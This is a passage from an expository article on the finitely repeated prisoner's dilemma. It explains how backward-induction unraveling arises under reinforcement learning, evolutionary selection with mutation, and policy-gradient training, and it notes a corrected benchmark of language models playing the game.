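so Q is 27. The true value falls from 27 in round two to 3 in round ten, and its average is 15. The agent's estimate is much too high near the end because it adds the value of future rounds that will not happen. Pardo and colleagues observed the same problem in a small grid world, where a Q-learner set off for goals that it didn't have time to reach. Methods that learn from complete returns avoid this particular error, but they still can't learn to act differently in the last round if they can't recognise it.

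Because the fixed end is hidden, it looks to the learner like a random end, with an 8/9 chance of another round. If that chance applied after every outcome, defecting once and then returning to cooperation would have an estimated value of 5 + (8/9) × 24, or about 26.3, compared with 27 for continuing to cooperate. The learner therefore cooperates even in round ten. A learner that could track the round number would defect in that round, because defecting yields 5 and cooperating yields 3.

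Pardo and colleagues studied robotics tasks in which an agent had to perform as well as possible within a time limit. Across 19 simulated control tasks, telling the agent how much time remained significantly improved performance and made training more stable. Without this information, training often failed badly when future rewards were not discounted. Giving the same information to two agents in a prisoner's dilemma also makes it possible for them to learn to defect in the last round.

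Researchers sometimes cut episodes short only for convenience, when they want a policy for an interaction that would continue. In that case, Pardo and colleagues recommend including the estimated value of continuing past the cutoff in the learning update. In the ten-round dilemma, even an agent that sees the round number would then learn as if an eleventh round followed. Defecting against tit-for-tat in round ten would gain 2 points but lose 3 in the imagined eleventh round. The game that a pair of agents trained on therefore depends on how the update treats the last step as well as on what the agents observe.

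Even if an agent can see the round number, the value of cooperating in round nine shifts as the opponent changes its behaviour in round ten. According to Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process*, each agent's task only looks like a single-agent problem while both agents are learning.

### Two tit-for-tat players without a clock

Suppose Ann and Bob both play tit-for-tat and see only the previous round's moves. They cooperate throughout and earn 30 points each. If Ann instead defects in every round, she earns 5 in round one and 1 in each of the next nine, for a total of 14.

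She could instead defect once and then return to cooperation. She would gain 2 points in that round, but Bob would defect in the next one while she cooperates, so she would get 0 instead of 3. A single defection in any of rounds one to nine therefore loses her 1 point overall. In round ten there is no next round, so she keeps the gain of 2 and finishes with 32.

Ann can't choose this last option, because round ten looks to her like every other round that follows mutual cooperation. A fixed rule for her specifies a move for the opening round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. This gives 32 rules, and none earns more than 30 against tit-for-tat. Occasional defection doesn't help either. If she defects after mutual cooperation with a small probability d and then returns to cooperation, she is about equally likely to defect in each of rounds two to ten. Defecting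 loses her 1 point in any of rounds two to nine and gains her 2 in round ten, so her expected total changes by about −6d.

Mutual cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium among policies whose actions can't depend on the round number. This doesn't contradict the proof that players defect in every round of every Nash equilibrium, because that proof allows any strategy, including one that defects only in round ten. If Ann receives the round number, she can use that strategy to earn 32, and mutual cooperation is no longer an equilibrium.

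An agent with a short memory can still use its own behaviour to keep time, like the agents that timed an interval with their gaze. Suppose Ann sees only the previous four rounds. She can recognise round four because only three rounds came before it. If she defects then and cooperates afterwards, she can still see her defection or Bob's retaliation through round nine. In round ten she sees four rounds of mutual cooperation for the first time, and she can use this as a signal to defect again. She loses 1 point from the first defection and gains 2 from the second, for a total of 31.

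Hiding the round number makes cooperation possible, but it doesn't ensure that agents will learn it. Two players who always defect are still in equilibrium. Cooperation may not last either. Against tit-for-tat, always cooperating earns 30, the same as playing tit-for-tat, so training puts little pressure on an agent to keep retaliating. If Bob's policy drifts to unconditional cooperation, Ann can earn 50 by defecting in every round.

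### A benchmark for the wrong game

The difference between a fixed length and a known horizon led to a correction in 2026. In *Quantal Response Equilibrium as a Measure of Strategic Sophistication*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) had seven language models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the ten-round example here. The first version of the paper described the game's length as hidden and random, with a commonly known maximum of 15 rounds. Under that description, backward induction predicts defection in every round, and Pechon-Elkins and Chun interpreted sustained cooperation of about 70% as a departure from that prediction.

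They later checked the original records and found that every game had lasted exactly 15 rounds. The prompt had shown the current round number but not the game's length or a maximum. They withdrew the comparison because the models had no known last round from which to reason backwards. An agent trained on thousands of 15-round games could have learned that round 15 was the last, but these models were not trained on the games and had no way to know.

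The check also changed the cooperation rates. Each reply was limited to 1,024 tokens (the units of text that a model produces), including hidden reasoning. The model Kimi K2 often reached this limit before answering. The software recorded an empty reply as defection, which affected 1,498 of the model's 1,920 moves in this game. The first version had claimed that Kimi K2 timed its defections strategically, but Pechon-Elkins and Chun retracted that claim.

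The recorded cooperation rate fell to 76% as the games went on, mostly because a model returned empty replies. This decline could be mistaken for a reaction to the approaching end. With the empty replies excluded, cooperation was 94.5% in the first two rounds, 89.4% in rounds nine and ten, and 89.5% in rounds 11 to 15.

### How to test what an agent has learned

A simple first test is to record the round in which an agent first defects, over many games against a partner that always cooperates. The full distribution is more informative than the average. In a ten-round game, an agent that can't tell which round it is in and defects with probability 0.1 in every round will first defect in round ten in only about 4% of games, and will never defect in about 35%. If first defections are concentrated in round ten, the agent has probably found a way to tell when it has reached that round.

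The final-round cooperation rate is useful only when compared with the rate in earlier rounds. For ten-round games between language models, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares it with the average for rounds one to eight. The final-round rate can also depend on how the partner played earlier. A tit-for-tat agent paired with S_8 will defect in round ten, but only because its partner defected in round nine. To separate retaliation from a response to the end of the game, researchers should also measure the final-round rate after nine rounds of mutual cooperation.

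Tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation look identical when both players cooperate, so a researcher has to make the partner defect to tell them apart. For example, the researcher can replace the partner's move in round four with a defection, then record whether the agent retaliates and whether it later returns to cooperation. Repeating this in round nine shows whether the agent still retaliates when the game is about to end. Aghajohari and colleagues use a more sustained version of this test, in which the opponent always defects.

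A researcher can test what information an agent uses to identify the last round by showing it a false round number or by running a longer game than those used in training. The table gives the expected results for four agents that trained on ten-round games and now face a partner that always cooperates. "Rounds left" includes the current round.

| Agent | First defection in a 15-round game | Response in round 5 if the display indicates the last round |
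|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat without a clock | None | Cooperates |
| S_9 using the displayed round number | Round 10 | Defects |
| S_9 counting in memory | Round 10 | Cooperates |
| S_9 using the displayed number of rounds left | Round 15 | Defects |

Real agents may give less clear results. A network with both a display and a memory will receive contradictory information, and an agent that has never seen "15 rounds left" may respond to it unpredictably. A shorter game can provide a further check, because an agent that counts up to ten will still cooperate in the last round if the game ends after seven.

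The remaining test freezes the agent's policy and measures how much an opponent could gain by playing the best response to it. Two tit-for-tat agents earn 30 points each, but an opponent with a clock can earn 32, a gain of 2. An opponent that sees only the previous round's moves and follows a fixed rule can gain nothing, so cooperation between these agents depends on neither of them being able to recognise the end. Neither kind of opponent can gain anything against an agent that always defects, so this test has to be read alongside the cooperation rate.

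In the ten-round game, a researcher can calculate the exact best response to a simple policy by working backwards from the last round. Larger games require an approximation. Aghajohari and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many possible continuations of the game before choosing each move. If the search finds a profitable response, the agent is exploitable. The agent may still be exploitable if the search finds none, because the search can miss profitable responses.

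## What do mutation and selection do to cooperation?

In a ten-round game, once players who defect only in round ten have spread through a population of full cooperators, players who also defect in round nine can do better still. Defection can keep spreading to earlier rounds in this way, following the steps of backward induction, until nobody cooperates. Whether it goes that far depends on which strategies are present, how often mutation brings back the missing ones, and how long the game lasts.

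### Selection and mutation in one equation

Lindgren and Verendel model an infinitely large population in which everyone plays everyone else. Strategy i makes up a share x_i of the population, and its share changes over time according to the replicator-mutation equation:

dx_i/dt = x_i (s_i − s − ε) + ε/n

Here s_i is the average score of strategy i against the current mix of opponents, and s is the average score of the whole population. The product x_i (s_i − s) describes selection. A strategy that scores 2 points above average grows at a rate of 2, so its share x_i grows by a factor of e², or about 7.4, in one unit of time if the gap stays the same. The share of a strategy that scores below average shrinks.

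The remaining terms describe mutation. Every strategy loses players at the rate ε, and the model spreads them evenly over all n strategies, so each strategy receives ε/n. These losses and gains cancel out across the population. With eleven strategies and ε at 0.001, a strategy that nobody uses gains about 0.00009 of the population per unit of time. If ε is zero, an absent strategy stays absent, even if it would do well.

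The selection part of the equation can describe imitation as well as reproduction. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) describes a population in which each agent compares its payoff with that of another agent picked at random. If the other agent earned more, the first switches to the other's strategy at a rate proportional to the difference.

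### Why S_8 does best in an even mix

S_k and S_(k+1) differ only in round k + 1, where S_k defects and S_(k+1) can still cooperate. In the ten-round game, the value of that extra round of cooperation depends on the opponent.

| Opponent | S_k earns | S_(k+1) earns | Advantage of S_k |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_j, which defects before S_k | 2j + 9 | 2j + 9 | 0 |
| S_k | 2k + 10 | 2k + 9 | 1 |
| S_(k+1) | 2k + 14 | 2k + 12 | 2 |
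| Any strategy that cooperates longer | 2k + 14 | 2k + 16 | −2 |

S_k therefore gains on S_(k+1) only if its share of the population, plus twice the share of S_(k+1), is larger than twice the combined share of all strategies that cooperate longer than S_(k+1). S_9 always gains on S_10, because no strategy cooperates longer than S_10. For the other pairs, the result depends on the mix of strategies in the population.

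If all eleven strategies from S_0 to S_10 are equally common, S_8 earns the most, averaging 19.45 points. S_7 and S_9 earn 19.36 each, and S_6 and S_10 earn 19.09. Constant defection earns the least, at 13.64. The population average is 17.73, so S_0 to S_3 initially become less common while the more cooperative strategies become more common.

However, S_10 keeps falling behind S_9, and as the longest cooperators become rarer, it becomes better to defect sooner. If S_10 were gone and the other ten strategies were equally common, S_7 would earn the most. If S_9 were gone too, S_6 would earn the most. In such an even mix, the best strategy is always two steps below the longest cooperator, so S_0 is the best when only S_0, S_1 and S_2 are left.

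Selection doesn't keep the mix even, and one strategy can take over. If nearly everyone plays S_8, the average score is 26. S_7 earns 28 and spreads, S_6 earns 26 and roughly holds its share, and S_5 earns 24 and shrinks. If S_7 starts with one player in a thousand and everyone else plays S_8, it reaches half of the population after about 3.7 units of time. Once S_7 is common, S_6 has the same 2-point advantage over it. The process stops at S_0, because S_0 earns 10 points against itself and any other threshold strategy earns 9 against it.

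### Selection without mutation

Without mutation, the later steps of this unraveling take much longer than the early ones. While nearly everyone plays S_8, S_4 scores 4 points below average, and its share falls by a factor of about 55 per unit of time. By the time S_5 has taken over and S_4 has an advantage, S_4 has to grow back from almost nothing. In a long game, each wait between takeovers is eventually about twice as long as the one before. A population can therefore seem settled on partial cooperation while it is still moving toward defection.

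In simulations, Nachbar (1992), in *Evolution in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, found that defectors exploited cooperation until it disappeared, but some populations first went through long periods of partial cooperation, which Nachbar calls pseudo-convergence. Shimizu and Takahashi (1996), in *Evolution of Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, also report that cooperation takes very long to decline when the players interact for many rounds.

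According to Lindgren and Verendel, Nachbar proved that cooperation dies out in the two-round game when the population starts from a mixture of strategies. *Evolutionary stability in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (Cressman, 1996) extended the result to any known number of rounds and showed that mutual defection is stable. Which strategies survive depends on the starting mixture. This is possible because many strategies defect against each other in every round and differ only in how they would respond to cooperation.

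Whether a population converges to defection also depends on which strategies are available. If the only strategies are S_0, S_5 and S_10, then against an S_10 player, S_10 earns 30 points, S_5 earns 24 and S_0 earns 14. A population of S_10 players is stable because nobody can defect in round ten without also defecting in the four rounds before it. Lindgren and Verendel use this example to show that restricting the strategies can create equilibria that the full game doesn't have.

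The best-known simulation of this kind, by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, had a similar problem. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, pointed out that Axelrod's restricted set of strategies had many cooperative equilibria and no equilibrium of pure defection. Cooperation's success there is therefore weak evidence about a game in which players can exploit the last round. In Nachbar's own simulations, which preserved the equilibria of the finite game, cooperation died out.

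Selection can favour cooperation when there is no last round. Russell and colleagues study an endless game with the same payoffs as the ten-round example. Each agent follows a fixed sequence of moves, and both agents in a pair restart their sequences whenever their moves differ. If agents give enough weight to later payoffs, a population can settle on sequences of mutual defection followed by permanent cooperation. For example, two opening rounds of defection are enough to deter later defection, because a defector gains 2 points but then gets 1 point instead of 3 in each of the next two rounds. In the ten-round game, this threat can't deter defection in round ten because the game ends before the agents can restart.

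### Rare mutations among threshold strategies

Mutation can speed up the unraveling of cooperation by supplying players who defect one round sooner. With a mutation rate ε of 0.001 and eleven strategies, S_4 settles at about 2 players in 100,000 while S_8 is common, because new mutants replace the S_4 players lost to selection. S_4 therefore doesn't have to recover from the far smaller share it would fall to without mutation, and each later takeover takes a similar amount of time.

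Mutation also supplies cooperators to a population of defectors. Suppose S_0 is common and mutation keeps the other ten strategies equally rare. Each loses 1 point against S_0 but can earn much more against the other cooperators. S_8 overtakes S_0 once the ten strategies together exceed about 13% of the population. If mutation is frequent enough to push them past this level, cooperation returns and then unravels again.

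Lindgren and Verendel observed this in simulations that started with everyone playing S_10. In the ten-round game they illustrate, a player gets 1 for mutual cooperation, 1.33 for defecting on a cooperator, 0.2 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector (3, about 4, 0.6 and 0 on the scale used here). Defection in the last round spread first, then defection in earlier rounds, until S_0 dominated. Cooperation later returned in repeated cycles at the higher of two mutation rates, but not at the lower rate of about 0.00024.

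They also proved that this return disappears near the defecting state when mutation is rare enough. For any payoffs in the range they consider, a population dominated by S_0 is a stable fixed point if ε is positive but small enough. This means that the shares stay constant and go back to the same values after a small disturbance.

The proof starts from the case without mutation. In the ten-round game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a few cooperative mutants in a population of S_0 players earn 9 points instead of 10, so their share shrinks at a rate of 1. A little mutation shifts the fixed point only slightly, leaving each of the ten other strategies with a share of about ε/11. Small disturbances die out at only slightly different rates, so these disturbances still disappear. With ε at 0.001, the cooperative strategies together make up about 0.09% of the population, far below the 13% they would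 need to overtake S_0.

This result is local, so a population that starts far from the fixed point might end up somewhere else. Lindgren and Verendel partly addressed this gap with simulations that started from full cooperation. As they lowered the mutation rate, cooperation recurred in a smaller and smaller range of games, and eventually in none. With only threshold strategies, rare mutation therefore appears to lead to the outcome that backward induction predicts.

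### Players who invite cooperation

A threshold player defects for the rest of the game after an early defection by the other player, so two threshold players can cooperate only if both do so from round one. Lindgren and Verendel added strategies that can begin cooperating later. A Convincer, written CC_k, cooperates in the first two rounds whatever the other player does in round one, then continues up to round k as long as the other player cooperates. A Follower, written DC_k, defects in round one. If the other player cooperated in that round, the Follower cooperates in round two and continues up to round k as long as the other player cooperates.

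For ten rounds, there are nine Convincers and nine Followers, since k runs from 2 to 10. Adding the eleven threshold strategies makes 29 in all. The table shows what three of these strategies earn against each other with the payoffs used here. Each number is the total for the row's strategy.

| | Against S_0 | Against DC_10 | Against CC_9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **S_0** | 10 | 10 | 18 |
| **DC_10** | 10 | 10 | 29 |
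| **CC_9** | 8 | 29 | 28 |

When the Convincer CC_9 meets a Follower, the Follower defects in round one and gets 5 points while CC_9 gets 0. Both then cooperate from round two to round nine. In round ten CC_9 defects and gets 5 points while the Follower gets 0, so each finishes with 29.

In a population of S_0 players, the Follower (DC_10) earns exactly as much as S_0. Nobody cooperates in round one, so nothing prompts the Follower to change its behaviour. Selection therefore can't remove Followers, and mutation slowly adds more. Lindgren and Verendel call this genetic drift, although in their infinite population it comes from a steady inflow of mutants instead of chance.

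A Convincer loses 2 points against S_0, so it dies out if Followers are rare. But if the Follower DC_10 makes up more than about 9.5% of the population and everyone else plays S_0, the Convincer CC_9 earns more than the average of 10 and spreads. Followers then spread as well, because they earn 29 against CC_9 while S_0 earns 18. Cooperation returns even though defecting from round one was a best response to every player in the original population.

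The recovery is temporary. A Follower that stops cooperating one round before CC_9 earns 32 against it, so DC_8 does better than DC_10. Earlier defection also spreads among Convincers, and cooperation unravels again until the population constantly defects. Followers then start to accumulate, beginning the next cycle.

Lindgren and Verendel chose the added strategies so that they wouldn't create cooperative equilibria like those in Axelrod's simulation. If you repeatedly remove strategies that never do better than an alternative and sometimes do worse, you are still left with only strategies that defect against each other in every round. But the equilibrium is less secure, because a player facing S_0 can now switch to a Follower without losing points, whereas any switch loses points when the set contains only threshold strategies.

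### When cycles persist

Whether the cycles continue as mutation becomes very rare depends on the payoffs. In numerical calculations for games of five, six and seven rounds, Lindgren and Verendel found a region of payoff values where no fixed point was stable, even as the mutation rate approached zero. In this region, mutual defection and defecting on a cooperator both give low payoffs relative to mutual cooperation. Elsewhere, a sufficiently low mutation rate produced a stable fixed point.

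For some payoffs, the population has both a stable fixed point, where it defects, and a stable cycle, in which cooperation recurs. A population that starts close enough to the fixed point stays there, while one that starts with full cooperation can enter the cycle and stay in it. So even if a population of defectors resists small disturbances, that doesn't establish that a cooperative population would end up defecting.

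Longer games support recurring cooperation for a wider range of payoffs, partly because a Convincer risks its first two rounds however long the game is, but can gain from cooperation in every later round. In a five-round game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, Convincers that wait until the last round to defect can spread among S_0 players and the most cooperative Followers once these Followers make up 18% of the population. In a twenty-round game with the same payoffs, just under 5% is enough.

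A population can return to cooperation repeatedly without cooperating most of the time. Lindgren and Verendel counted a population as oscillating if its average payoff repeatedly rose to at least 5% above that of full defection, though the peaks were often much higher. As they lowered the mutation rate, the cooperative share of each cycle fell towards zero.

Followers take a long time to accumulate if selection treats them the same as S_0, because their share then grows only through mutation. The waiting time is roughly proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the mutation rate. Once cooperation begins, selection drives the unraveling, and a lower mutation rate delays each takeover much less. If ε falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, the wait becomes about a thousand times longer, while a takeover by a rare strategy takes only about twice as long.

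For payoffs in this region, a very small mutation rate can have a different effect from no mutation. Cressman's result rules out recurring cooperation when the mutation rate ε is exactly zero, but cycles can continue at every positive rate that Lindgren and Verendel tested. They included only 29 selected strategies, and adding others could strengthen the cycles or stop them. Still, their result shows that an evolving population does not necessarily settle on defection, even when defection is the only equilibrium outcome.

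### Drift in the centipede game

A similar instability appears in the centipede game, where players take turns deciding whether to stop or pass. If every first mover stops immediately, the second mover's plan is never used. Second movers who would pass therefore earn as much as those who would stop, and mutation can make them common enough that first movers would earn more by passing.

*Cycles of Learning in the Centipede Game* (Ponti, 2000) studies a broad class of dynamics in which strategies that earn more grow faster. Without a separate drift term, these dynamics converge to the backward-induction outcome. Ponti's 1996 working paper of the same title added drift and found that this outcome is unstable, especially in longer games. Lindgren and Verendel report that Ponti's simulations had recurring periods of cooperation but did not settle whether these would persist at negligible mutation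 rates.

Gintis, Cressman and Ruijgrok studied the effect of recurrent mutation as its rate approaches zero. According to Lindgren and Verendel, they found that an n-player centipede game has a unique limiting equilibrium that is far from the subgame-perfect one but gives the same payoffs. This suggests that the strategies in the two equilibria differ mainly in what players would do at turns the game doesn't reach. They also showed that in finite games more generally, the limit need not be subgame perfect.

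Hart (2002), in *Evolutionary Dynamics and Backward Induction*, found more support for backward induction. In Hart's models, the backward-induction equilibrium is the only evolutionarily stable outcome when mutation is rare and populations are large. Like Aumann's theorem, this result covers the centipede game but not the repeated prisoner's dilemma. These results come from different models of mutation and selection, so rare mutation alone doesn't determine whether a population will follow backward induction.

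Cooperation also depends on how players revise their strategies. *Best experienced payoff dynamics and cooperation in the centipede game* (Sandholm, Izquierdo and Izquierdo, 2019) replaces selection on average payoffs with a testing rule. A player who reconsiders tries each strategy a fixed number of times, each time against a new opponent, and adopts the one with the highest total payoff. This rule leads to cooperative play. With only one trial per strategy, a player may choose to pass because the opponent in that trial happened to cooperate, even if stopping earns more on average. More trials reduce the role of luck, but Sandholm and colleagues found that testing each strategy many times leads to cycles instead of a steady state.

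### Chance in a small population

In a finite population, a strategy that does poorly when rare can by chance become common enough to do well. In *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005) studied populations of players who always defected, always cooperated or played tit-for-tat. Players reproduced in proportion to their success, with occasional mutations. The population cycled from constant defection to tit-for-tat, then to constant cooperation and back to constant defection.

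In one example, Imhof and colleagues used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.1 and an average of ten rounds, and subtracted 0.8 points per game from tit-for-tat players for the effort of keeping track of the opponent. A rare tit-for-tat player then earns 8.3 points against defectors, who earn 10 against each other. If the share of tit-for-tat players rises above about 10% by chance, they earn more than the defectors. Once tit-for-tat is common, constant cooperators earn 30 points, compared with 29.2 for tit-for-tat, because they don't have to keep track of the opponent. They spread, which lets defectors invade, since a defector earns 50 points against a constant cooperator.

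Constant defection is the only strict Nash equilibrium among the three strategies, meaning that a player who switches from it alone always loses points. Yet Imhof and colleagues found that, in the long run, the population can spend almost all its time playing tit-for-tat. In Lindgren and Verendel's cycles, by contrast, the share of time spent cooperating approaches zero as mutation becomes rare.

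Because the strategy sets differ, this result is only limited evidence about games with a known last round. None of the three strategies depends on the round number, so the model leaves out players who follow tit-for-tat until the last round and then defect. It therefore can't show whether tit-for-tat would survive if such players appeared.

### Players who choose how far ahead to look

Mutation can also change how early a player learns that the end is near. *Three Steps Ahead* (Heller, 2014) treats this as an evolving ability. The length of the game is random, with a high probability of continuing after each round. A player with ability L1 learns the length when one round is left, and a player with L3 when three rounds are left. Looking further ahead may or may not carry a payoff penalty. Each player has a probability p of learning the opponent's ability before play begins.

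If all players look equally far ahead, a mutant who looks one step further can defect one round sooner and earn more, as S_7 does among S_8 players. This suggests an arms race towards ever longer foresight. Heller shows that this race can stop at a stable mixture of L1 and L3 when p is neither too close to zero nor too close to one. Both types cooperate until near the end. L1 players defect only in the last round, while L3 players defect in the last two, or the last three if they know they face another L3 player.

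An L1 player loses a point by cooperating in the second-to-last round while an L3 opponent defects. But when the L3 player knows that its opponent has limited foresight, both cooperate for one more round than two players known to be L3 would. At the right mix of L1 and L3 players, this benefit offsets the loss and the two types earn the same. The L1 players resemble the partners committed to tit-for-tat in the model by Kreps and colleagues, except that they earn as much as anyone else in the population.

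Heller proves that the mixture of L1 and L3 can withstand rare mutants, but doesn't follow a population from its starting point to that mixture. Other stable populations exist, including some that alternate between cooperation and defection. The mixture is the only stable population in which players cooperate early on, provided that the payoff from mutual cooperation is more than three times the payoff from mutual defection.

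The model also assumes that defecting always gains exactly 1 point over cooperating, though Heller reports qualitatively similar results without this assumption. The results depend more on players sometimes, but not always, learning each other's foresight ability. If they almost never learn it, L1 benefits too little from its limited foresight to survive. If they almost always learn it, the arms race resumes and no stable population cooperates in the early rounds.

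## How does gradient training change strategies differently?

Selection replaces complete strategies with others that earn more, while gradient training gradually changes how likely each agent is to cooperate after each history the agents reach. Both processes favour defection in round ten, but they differ in how quickly defection spreads and which parts of a strategy they leave unchanged.

### How quickly a probability changes

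After a particular history, such as nine rounds of mutual cooperation, an agent cooperates with probability p. That history occurs in an episode with probability h. The advantage of cooperating, A, is the agent's expected total payoff from this round onwards if it cooperates now, minus its expected total if it defects. In round ten, A is −2 if the partner is certain to cooperate and −1 if the partner is certain to defect.

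Many policies use a softmax function, which turns unrestricted numbers called logits into probabilities. With two actions, one logit z is enough:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 gives a cooperation probability p of 0.5, and a logit of about 4.6 gives p = 0.99. A small change in the logit changes p by about p(1 − p) times that amount. This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so the same change in the logit changes p much less for an agent that almost always cooperates.

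A small rise in p changes the expected return by hA times the size of the rise, because the history occurs with probability h. A small rise in z therefore changes the expected return by h p(1 − p) A times its size, and gradient ascent moves z at this rate. Converting the movement of z into a movement of p brings in the factor p(1 − p) a second time:

dp/dt = h p²(1 − p)² A

One unit of time here is 1/η updates, where η is the learning rate. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) derives the same squared terms for REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. Its equation has an extra factor of 2 because the policy has a separate logit for each of the two actions, and each update changes both.

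For a population that makes a single choice between cooperating and defecting, with a share p cooperating, the replicator equation is

dp/dt = p(1 − p) A

The factor p(1 − p) appears only once. To see how much this matters, suppose that the history is certain to occur and that the partner already defects in round ten, so defecting there gains 1 point. The table gives the time p takes to fall to 0.5, found by solving the two equations, not by experiment.

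| Starting value of p | Softmax gradient | Replicator equation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 13 | 2.2 |
| 0.99 | 108 | 4.6 |
| 0.999 | 1,013 | 6.9 |

With a learning rate of 0.05, the 108 time units in the middle row equal about 2,160 updates. If defecting gained 2 points instead of 1, all the times would halve. An agent that starts ten times less likely to defect takes roughly ten times as long to change under the softmax gradient, but only 2.3 units longer under the replicator equation.

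The decline slows again once p falls below 0.5. It takes another 108 units for p to fall from 0.5 to 0.01, and about 900 more to reach 0.001. A little cooperation in the last round can therefore remain long after an agent has mostly learned to defect.

A slow change in one round can also delay changes in others. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, built a single-agent task in which states form a chain and the right action in one state depends on what the agent has learned in others. Even though the agent had exact gradients and started with every action equally likely, the number of updates it needed to learn the right action in a state was at least roughly the number needed two states earlier, raised to the power of 1.5. If one state took 1,000 updates, the state two places further along would take more than 30,000.

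Unraveling also proceeds along a chain, because an agent's reason to defect in round nine depends on what its partner does in round ten. But Li and colleagues designed their task to be hard, and it has discounted rewards and only one learner. Their result makes a long delay in the ten-round game plausible but doesn't show that one occurs.

### Learning rules without the slowdown

The second factor of p(1 − p) appears because ordinary gradient ascent measures the size of a step by the change in the logit. A natural gradient instead measures it by the change in the agent's behaviour. For the single logit above, this means dividing the ordinary gradient by h p(1 − p), so the logit moves at the rate A and p follows the replicator equation exactly. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) reports the same relationship for an agent that learns how much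 weight to give each of several complete policies. Natural gradient ascent matches the replicator equation, while ordinary gradient ascent only resembles it.

*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) proposed a simpler remedy that changes one line of the usual algorithm. The update moves each action's logit by that action's advantage over the policy's average, without first multiplying the advantage by the action's current probability. For a policy that makes one choice and can evaluate every action, this is the replicator equation in discrete steps. With a neural network, it works like a natural gradient applied only to the policy's output.

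The first example from Hennes and colleagues shows why the missing factor matters when an opponent changes. In matching pennies, the learner wins by matching its opponent's choice of heads or tails. The opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. A softmax gradient learner becomes nearly certain to play heads, then takes a long time to switch to tails. When they added a third action that always lost, this learner's shortfall against the best fixed action grew in proportion to the number of rounds. The shortfall of Hedge, an older algorithm equivalent to their method in this setting, stayed constant.

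They also trained neural networks on two simplified poker games and the bidding game Goofspiel, reversing the payoffs at intervals during training. Their method approached equilibrium faster and ended closer to it than the softmax gradient did in all three games. In these games, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the experiments provide evidence about how quickly agents adapt, not about cooperation. In the ten-round dilemma, an agent that adapts faster would probably learn to defect sooner.

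The times in the table therefore apply to only one kind of learner. Li and colleagues point out that natural gradients underlie PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard method for training neural network policies. PPO only approximates a natural gradient, so its speed could lie anywhere between the two columns or depend on other settings instead.

### How defection moves back a round

Suppose that an agent has learned to defect in round ten, and that its partner still cooperates in round nine. Let a be the partner's probability of cooperating in round ten if the agent cooperates now, and b the probability if it defects now. In round ten, the agent will earn 5 points if the partner cooperates and 1 if not. Its expected totals for the two rounds are

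cooperate in round nine: 3 + 1 + 4a

defect in round nine: 5 + 1 + 4b

Cooperating in round nine is better only if it raises the partner's chance of cooperating in round ten by more than 50 percentage points, which means a − b must be greater than one half. If a is 0.8 and b is 0.1, cooperating earns 7.2 and defecting earns 6.4. If training then lowers a to 0.5, cooperating earns only 6, so the gradient in round nine changes direction.

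If the partner always cooperates in round ten, the agent has no reason to cooperate in round nine, because its choice doesn't affect what the partner does next. The agent needs a partner that uses round ten to reward cooperation in round nine and punish defection. But training always pushes the partner towards defection in round ten, whatever happened before, so it gradually removes the reward.

The order in which rounds change depends on whether both agents have learned equally fast. The table shows how many points an agent gains by defecting for the first time in a given round, compared with keeping its current strategy. After any defection, both agents defect in every remaining round.

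| Agent | Partner | Round 7 | Round 8 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S_10 | S_10 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| S_9 | S_10 | −6 | −4 | −2 | already defects |
| S_10 | S_9 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| S_9 | S_9 | −2 | 0 | 2 | already defects |

If both agents start from S_10 and learn at the same speed, defection moves back one round at a time, as in backward induction.

If one agent learns faster, it reaches S_9 while its partner still plays S_10. Training then strengthens the faster agent's cooperation in round nine, since defecting there would lose it 2 points. The slower agent is exploited in round ten, but defecting there would gain it only 1 point, while defecting in round nine would gain it 3. If the faster agent's policy stayed fixed and the slower agent started out cooperating with probability 0.99 in both rounds, the softmax equation implies that after about 36 units of time the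 slower agent would be as likely to defect as to cooperate in round nine. By then, its probability of cooperating in round ten after nine rounds of mutual cooperation would still be above 0.98.

Once the slower agent usually defects in round nine, the players rarely reach round ten after nine rounds of mutual cooperation. The agent then gets little further training in that situation and may stay willing to cooperate there. These steps follow from the payoffs and the learning equation, and they suggest that an agent can defect early without having learned to defect in the last round after unbroken cooperation.

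### Histories that rarely occur

Gradient training changes p, the probability of cooperating after a given history, in proportion to h, the probability of that history. Suppose an agent cooperates with probability 0.99 after some history, and defecting there would gain it 1 point. Training takes about 108 units of time to lower that probability to 0.5 if the history occurs in every episode, but about 10,800 if it occurs in 1% of them. The method of Hennes and colleagues removes one factor of p(1 − p) from the rate of change, but agents that learn from sampled games still learn slowly after rare histories, because the method updates only the situations that occur in those games.

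Selection is also weak when strategies rarely behave differently, but mutation can still change the population, as it did by adding Followers in Lindgren and Verendel's model. Gradient training has no equivalent of mutation when a policy stores a separate probability for every history, because the probability for a history that never occurs in training keeps its initial value.

A neural network uses the same weights in many situations instead of storing a separate probability for each, so training in one round can change the agent's behaviour in another. In a very simple policy, the logit is u + v(t/10), where t is the round number and u and v are the only weights. An update based on round ten that moves that round's logit by 1 also moves the logit by 0.95 in round nine, 0.75 in round five and 0.55 in round one. Defection could therefore appear in earlier rounds before defecting there would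 raise the agent's total payoff.

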